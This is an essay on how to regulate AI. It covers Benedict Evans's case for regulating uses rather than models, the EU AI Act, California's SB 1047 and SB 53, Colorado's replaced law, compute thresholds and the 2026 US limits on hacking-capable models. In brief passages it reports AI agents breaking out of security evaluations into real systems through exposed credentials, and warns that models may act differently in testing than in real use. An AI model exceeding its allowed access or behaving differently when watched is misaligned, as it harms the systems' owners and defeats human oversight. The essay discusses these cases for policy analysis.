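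A developer can at least close a user's account on a commercial service, but once it publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies or monitor how people use them. Howard concedes that other developers can always strip the safeguards out of open-source software, and says regulation can only define what is legal.

Uren thinks governments should stop trying to keep dangerous models from criminals, which he calls "an unwinnable battle", and work on securing computer systems instead. Evaluators compared the Chinese open-weight model Kimi 2.5 with American frontier models released only about two months earlier. It was competitive on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws. An American or British law governing model releases would not have bound its developer.

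He is probably right that no single country can contain such an ability for long. But a two-month delay can still be useful if software makers use it to fix flaws, and Glasswing was meant to give defenders that time.

Governments have more places to intervene against biological weapons than against hacking. A would-be attacker needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as information, so authorities can license laboratories and make suppliers screen orders for dangerous genetic sequences. Wang and colleagues recommend looking at this whole chain rather than at the AI alone. Hacking has fewer physical bottlenecks, so a head start for defenders matters more.

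### Models that act as agents

Unlike an engine, an AI agent (a model with a goal and access to tools) works out its own steps, some of which its user may never have wanted. Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. The intended use in each case was a security test, so a list of forbidden applications would not have prevented this.

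But someone gave those agents their access. An organisation that runs an agent can restrict what it can access, monitor what it does and pay for any damage it causes, much as employers are responsible for their staff. Rules of this kind apply to the deployer and can be written without a theory of how the model works, so they are probably the best place to start.

Unlike an employer, who can check references, a deployer mostly has to trust the developer's account of how a model behaves. Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023 that models sometimes act differently in testing and in real use. If security evaluations can affect real systems outside the test, an ordinary business will have trouble containing an agent too. The deployer's duties therefore depend partly on the developer finding and disclosing dangerous behaviour first.

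### Why a general model is a poor target

Wang and colleagues explain better than Evans does why a law on models tends to go wrong. Older AI systems each did one job, such as scoring job applicants or borrowers, and many of them raised similar questions about fairness and explanation. A general-purpose model can do those jobs and also write children's stories, draft contracts and write code. Its uses share mostly technical features, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it. Wang and colleagues argue that rules based on those features are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

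Companies can also get around technical definitions by changing their methods. European rules on genetically modified crops targeted one laboratory method, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations. The resulting crops may be at least as risky.

Even so, Wang and colleagues accept rules on the technology as a last resort, if rules on use cannot practically deal with a danger, if the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and if the benefits outweigh the costs. Criminal hacking meets the first condition, and AISI's December result largely meets the second. Whether the benefits outweigh the costs is harder to settle, because defenders need the same ability and foreign open-weight models limit what any national rule can achieve. Testing and staged access are therefore easier to justify than a ban.

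Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, worries about what happens after such a law passes. In Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, he imagines an agency that a state sets up to police catastrophic risks from frontier models. The catastrophes don't happen, and the staff want to prove their worth. Meanwhile, parents begin to teach their children at home with the same models, which threatens jobs in public schools. Teachers' unions and legislators pressure the agency, which looks for faults in the developers' safety paperwork. It subpoenas records, perhaps sues, gets more powers in return, and ends up regulating education.

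The incentives Ball describes are real, but his story depends on the agency having little to do, and an agency monitoring models' hacking abilities in 2026 would have been busy. Use-based regulation wouldn't remove the political pressure either, because it would put AI teaching under the education authorities, who are closer to the unions than a model regulator would be. A narrow legal mandate would protect against drift better than moving the job to another department. One reader commented on Ball's essay that a minimal law might also prevent a much worse one after a scandal.

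### Evans's own answer

Evans addressed the more alarming possibilities in *Ways to think about AGI* in May 2024, two months after his essay on AI ethics. He begins with a story that his grandfather published in 1946 under the name Murray Leinster. A computer on a worldwide network starts to give helpful answers to every request, including one for an undetectable poison. People panic about its "censorship circuits" until they work out what to unplug. The story illustrates the objection to Evans's own view rather well, because both the danger and the remedy lie in the general-purpose machine itself.

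Evans first argues that nobody knows how large the risk is. Experts disagree about whether AGI is close, and they have no theory of what general intelligence is or why language models work so well. That is still a fair description of the AGI debate, but testers can measure hacking ability without a theory of intelligence. Evans wrote that nobody could put people and ChatGPT on a chart and draw a line to where they meet. AISI and Epoch AI now chart hacking ability over time, although AISI's trend lines have not lasted long. Uncertainty about the risk is also a good reason to test models before releasing them.

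Evans then rejects the usual analogies. He writes that AI is not like nuclear fission, a bioweapon or a meteorite, because people know what those are, and a giant meteorite could only be bad. He prefers to compare AI with an Apollo programme that has no theory of gravity, in which the rocket is going up but nobody knows how far away the moon is. This scepticism about analogies is healthy, but it also applies to his own comparisons of AI with cars and spreadsheets. He could reply that those comparisons concern today's uses, while the fission analogy concerns a hypothetical future machine. That distinction was easier to maintain in 2024 than it is now, when one model can both draft a letter and break into a simulated company network.

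Evans then asks what anyone could do if the pessimists are right. He says the methods are public, open models are spreading and the necessary chips will eventually be everywhere, so "you can't ban mathematics". The spread of open-weight models since then supports him. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributed the falling cost of AI-assisted attacks largely to the availability of hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". But Evans was thinking in decades, and a rule can be useful for a much shorter time. Rules can also require a developer to test a model, report the results or give defenders early access without banning anything.

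Evans ends his argument with his usual forecast that AI will become just more software. He writes that it will cause more pain and scandals, but life will go on. He describes this as the answer he prefers, so he is open about how much his temperament shapes the forecast.

The evidence from British officials supports Evans more than the headlines suggest. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that the danger had grown "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could find long-tolerated flaws on a new scale. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that AI was also helping to fix these flaws, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Officials had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. Three weeks later the NCSC reported a marked rise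 in AI-assisted attacks since September, but none used a new kind of weakness.

So far the harms look like ordinary software harms, and ordinary security work reduces them. The tool is less ordinary because, unlike a spreadsheet, it can break into a network by itself. By December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) was warning of a change for every organisation.

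### One model, three uses

Suppose a bank uses a frontier model for mortgage decisions, a drug company uses it to look for medicines, and a software company uses it to find flaws in its code.

| Use and possible harm | Who could notice | Who could prevent it | Rule that would reach them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages: unfair refusals | The lender, or a regulator with its records | The lender | Lending law |
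| Drug discovery: an unsafe medicine | Trial doctors, medicines regulators | The drug company | Medicines law |
| Drug discovery: someone designs a poison | The developer, if it runs the model; chemical suppliers | Suppliers, and partly the developer | Supply controls, tests of the model |
| Software flaws: a criminal breaks in | Testers before release; the victim afterwards | The developer, the software's maker, the victim | Tests and staged access, security duties, criminal law |

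Evans's approach works well for mortgages. An applicant sees only one refusal, but the lender can compare thousands of decisions and look for a pattern of bias. Even if the bias came from the model's training, the lender can stop using the model for mortgage decisions. American lenders must already give reasons for a refusal, whatever software they use.

Medicines law also works for an AI-designed drug, because trials start from the assumption that a new drug might be dangerous. An AI-designed poison is harder to regulate. Anderljung and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers asked a drug-discovery system for the most toxic molecules it could find, and it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. That system did only one job, so a law limited to general-purpose frontier models would not have covered it. Anderljung and colleagues recommend more targeted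 rules for such systems.

An engineer looking for software flaws to fix and an attacker looking for flaws to exploit want the same answer from the model. Before release, the developer can measure how well the model finds flaws and let the people who maintain important software use it first. Once the developer has published the weights, it can do little more, and protection depends on how quickly those maintainers fix their flaws and everyone else installs the updates.

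## What have lawmakers chosen, and how has Evans responded?

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have regulated both AI applications and AI models, and so far the rules on models have lasted better. The European Union has postponed its rules on high-risk uses, and Colorado replaced its law on such uses before it took effect. The EU and California both have laws that bind developers of frontier models. Evans is critical of the European law and scathing about the limits that Washington put on new models in 2026, though he accepts that the danger that prompted those limits was real.

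| Law | What brings a company under it | Who mainly has to comply | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | A purpose on the Act's list, such as hiring | The application's provider; some duties for deployers | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Offering such a model in the EU, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | The developer | Applies since August 2025 |
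| California's SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations | The developer | Applies since January 2026 |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Software that influences major decisions about people | Developers and deployers | Starts in January 2027 |

### How the EU AI Act came to cover models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, dealt almost entirely with uses of AI. It banned a few, such as social scoring by governments. It classed others as high-risk, including software that sorts job applicants, marks exams or assesses credit, and it put most of the duties on the companies that sell those systems. Chatbot providers only had to make sure people were told they were talking to a machine, and the draft left spam filters and most other software alone.

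That is closer to Evans's advice than the Act's name suggests. But the Act regulates systems for marking exams and systems for assessing asylum claims under the same headings: risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Evans would have education authorities handle the first and immigration authorities handle the second.

The draft also had a gap for general-purpose models, because whether a system was high-risk depended on its intended purpose, and the developer of such a model has no particular purpose in mind. EU governments were already discussing this problem in late 2021, and the release of ChatGPT a year later made it urgent. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules on these models with codes of conduct. They mostly failed, and the final Act of 2024 has a separate chapter on general-purpose models.

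Under that chapter, the developer of any general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation that regulators can ask for
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

Developers who publish their weights under a free licence can skip the first two. The second is roughly the disclosure that small deployers need from powerful developers.

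The Act places further duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes in any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations. They must notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026 and gave developers of older models until August 2027 to comply.

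The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow, and the EU postponed the rules. The law firm Cooley says the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The rules will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI inside products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry.

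The Omnibus relaxed the Act, but it also gave a bigger enforcement role to the AI Office, the supervisor within the Commission, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Slovenian regulator AKOS lists two new bans that took effect on 2 December 2026, one on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and one on those that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans target a specific harm, as Evans thinks rules should, and both apply to sellers as well as users.

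Evans dislikes the Act. He wrote in his newsletter of 27 July 2025 that President Biden's AI policy started from the belief that Washington had "missed" social media and had to get hold of AI in time (Evans, 2025). The result, he said, was a long list of speculative harms and a basic hostility to open source and start-ups, which let the big technology companies set the agenda. In his view the EU's Act has "much the same premises and consequences". The complaint about open source is only partly fair, given the Act's exemptions for free models. His complaint about start-ups is stronger, because the high-risk duties fall on whoever sells the hiring or credit software, often a small company.

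### What a compute threshold measures

A compute threshold counts the arithmetic that goes into training a model. For most language models, a good estimate is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training data):

total operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. This took roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold but below the Californian one. The 70-billion-parameter version took about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below both. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would need about a month to perform 10^25 operations.

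Legislators like this number because a developer can calculate it before training starts, and nobody has to agree on a test of how dangerous the model is. It also spares universities and small companies, which can't afford that much computing.

But a computing threshold measures what went into a model rather than what the model can do. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a method called distillation, and get much of the ability with a fraction of the computing. Better training methods also reduce the computing needed over time. A model can do better on hard problems by spending longer on each answer, but the threshold doesn't count that computing because it happens after training. Small specialised systems, such as the drug-discovery program that designed poisons, fall below the threshold entirely. Biden's 2023 order tried to address this with a threshold a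 thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

The threshold also catches models that pose little danger. A mediocre model trained wastefully can cross it, just as a model that excels at hacking can. The threshold also gets easier to cross every year. When the EU was negotiating, only GPT-4 and perhaps one or two other models had reached 10^25 operations. By the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above that level. American officials had the same problem with export limits on fast computers in the 1990s.

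How much this matters depends on what the law does when a model crosses the line. If a company only has to test its model and report the results, a few unnecessary reports do little harm. A ban or a heavy liability would need a much better measure. The EU treats its number as a presumption, so a developer can argue that its model is harmless. The Commission can also designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its abilities or how many businesses use it. That power is the only protection against a small but dangerous model, and it works only if somebody notices the model first.

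### California's veto and its second attempt

SB 1047, the bill that Andrew Ng opposed with his example of the electric motor, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued violators.

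Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it did not consider whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, or used for critical decisions or with sensitive data. The bill would have applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions. Evans had made a very similar argument six months earlier.

Newsom's complaint fits mortgage decisions better than it fits the harms in the bill. A criminal who uses a model to attack a power grid may be sitting at home, which is not a high-risk setting. Newsom also objected that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so a law about the largest ones could give the public "a false sense of security". Unlike his first objection, this one is a reason to examine more models, chosen by a better measure than size. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait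 for a catastrophe before acting.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops most of what the industry had fought. Every developer above the threshold must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. They must also send summaries to the state of the risks from models they use only internally. The law protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

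Under SB 53, each company writes its own safety framework, and the state can punish it for not following that framework. This partly addresses Evans's worry about rules going out of date, because companies can revise their frameworks as the technology changes. But SB 53 sets no safety standard itself, so a company with a weak framework can comply fully. The law does require California's technology department to review its definitions every year from 2027, so the 10^26 threshold could change.

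### Colorado's law on uses

Colorado's experience should worry Evans, who thinks use-based regulation is the sensible kind. In May 2024 the state passed a law on the use of AI in important decisions about jobs, health care, education, housing and other necessities. The law had no provisions on computing power. It required developers and deployers of these systems to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination, and it required annual impact assessments.

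Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law with "reservations", according to the privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Attempts to amend it failed in the 2025 session, and the legislature then moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and on 24 April 2026 the US Justice Department joined the suit. The legal news site LawFuel describes this as the federal government's first attempt to overturn a state AI law. The department argued that the law's provisions on diversity violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Three days later a magistrate judge froze enforcement. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that the state's attorney general had also said he would not enforce the law while a replacement was pending.

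That replacement, SB 26-189, passed the two chambers by 57 to 6 and 34 to 1, and Polis signed it on 14 May. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), it covers "automated decision making technology" that "materially influences" consequential decisions about people, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. The new law drops the duty of care and the annual assessments but still requires companies to tell people about the technology and keep records. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation.

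Nobody had to comply with the 2024 law, so there is no record of what compliance would have cost. Politically, the law led to two years of argument, a federal lawsuit and a much weaker replacement. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing concern about overregulation and cites the EU's delay as another sign of that concern.

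One reason for the difference is the number of companies involved. A law on hiring, lending and housing affects thousands of employers, banks and landlords, many of whom don't think of themselves as AI companies. SB 53 affects a handful of very rich developers, several of whom were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and it requires less of them. The survival of the model rules is therefore weak evidence that they work better, but it shows that use-based regulation is more burdensome than its supporters sometimes suggest.

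Evans could fairly answer that he never wanted a law like the 2024 one, which put hospitals, landlords and employers under a single AI statute. American law already forbids discrimination in lending, hiring and housing, whatever software a company uses. The new version is slightly closer to his position, because it describes what the software does to people instead of calling it artificial intelligence.

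### Washington's improvised limits

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the United States had no federal law on frontier models, and the company itself decided who could use the model. President Trump had revoked Biden's order, which included a reporting threshold, on his first day back in office.

Within weeks the White House had asked Anthropic not to give access to anyone else. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials apparently feared the wrong people would get access to the model's hacking abilities, and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve more customers as well as the government. The White House had no specific authority to block a release and no definite threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but that would have worsened its already bad relations with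 the administration, which had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Dean Ball, the critic of model regulators who had by then advised the Trump administration, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime."

By June the limits had become stricter. Evans (2026) reported in his newsletter of 28 June that the government had relaxed them slightly, letting Anthropic offer its latest models, but only to about 100 named American companies and government agencies, including their foreign employees. OpenAI then released new models and faced the same restrictions.

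A week later, on 5 July, Evans (2026) wrote that the US had lifted its "export controls" on Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's model was still under some kind of restriction. If these were in fact export controls, the legal basis was firmer than in the spring. American law lets the government require a licence for sending sensitive technology abroad, and it counts giving that technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. That would explain the mention of foreign employees, but export controls are still an odd way to decide which American companies may use an American product.

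OpenAI's restriction seems to have been short. On 12 July, Evans (2026) described OpenAI's new 5.6 models as roughly level with Anthropic's Fable in the market. By December, people who were not on any approved list were using later and stronger models. In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a weekly survey of AI news, called GPT 6.2 Astra the latest frontier model and said he still mostly used Claude Opus 5.5. The summer's limits evidently did not become a general system for licensing new models.

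### What Evans accepted

Evans took the danger seriously from the beginning, though he did not propose a rule when he wrote about Mythos on 12 April. Evans (2026) described it as a security researcher who can check everything at once, remember all of it and make every connection. He often compares AI to having a million interns, but here he compared it to one intern who can listen to a million customer calls. He noted Anthropic's record of "apocalyptic and somewhat questionable statements", but added that security people were giving this one a lot more credence.

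By 28 June there was a policy, and Evans called it "a mess", in which unqualified officials banned and unbanned products with no process or transparency. He laughed at Anthropic and the safety campaigners for asking for restrictions for years and then objecting when they got them. He was nearly as critical of the technology investors who had backed Trump because they thought Biden's AI rules were arbitrary. But he also wrote that serious people took the cyber threat very seriously, and that "doing something is reasonable".

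Evans doubted that this measure would work. He thought Chinese developers were at most a year behind, and perhaps much closer. Anthropic had accused Alibaba of using 29 million fake accounts to distil its models, and China has a black market in access to Western models. Two weeks later Evans added a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google were selling access to the Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese companies that the US has blacklisted. He also thought that, as a side effect, companies that fear losing their American model overnight have a reason to switch to open-weight models, which no government can turn off.

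Evans's comment that "doing something is reasonable" shows at most that he accepts some government response to a danger that comes from a model's abilities, not that he thinks some models need rules of their own. The restrictions applied to models regardless of what customers wanted them for. His 2024 essay might have led one to expect an objection on that ground, but he objected to the process and the likely results. Still, "something" could equally mean faster repairs to vulnerable software, or a temporary measure while defenders catch up. On 5 July he wrote that "The security issues are real" and again complained about the lack of due process, without saying what a proper process would be.

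His complaint creates a problem for his case against regulating AI itself. Due process would require rules about models, written in advance, that set out which ones the government may restrict, on what evidence, for how long, and how a company can appeal. Transformer drew this conclusion in the spring, arguing that a government improvises when its legislature has failed to act.

Evans supplied the counterargument in the same July newsletter. Google had just lost its final appeal against a €4.1 billion European fine from 2018 over Android, its phone software, and he thought the dispute had become irrelevant in the meantime. Technology moves faster than regulators' due process, he wrote, which leaves them with much the same dilemma that Collingridge described in 1980. But that makes rules agreed in advance look better than slow, case-by-case procedure. He also asked who would count as a lab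 under a proposal for the US government to own 5% of every AI lab. Legislators writing a law on frontier models face much the same question, and they have answered it crudely, with compute thresholds.

### The September calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in AI development, which goes well beyond anything in SB 53. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies must make models more capable at a slower rate, so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He named loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption as the risks, and said that progress would still seem fast. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that leaders of other large AI companies added their support within days. Amodei has since published a second part, which Mowshowitz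 says contains a five-part plan for legislation.

Evans wrote his June and July newsletters before all this, so they do not settle what he would think of it. A limit on the pace of development is very far from his approach, because it restricts the developer before a model exists, let alone an application. His doubts about the summer's restrictions would also apply. If Chinese developers are less than a year behind, they would catch up within a year if only America slowed down, and Amodei would have to show that companies and governments could use that time well.
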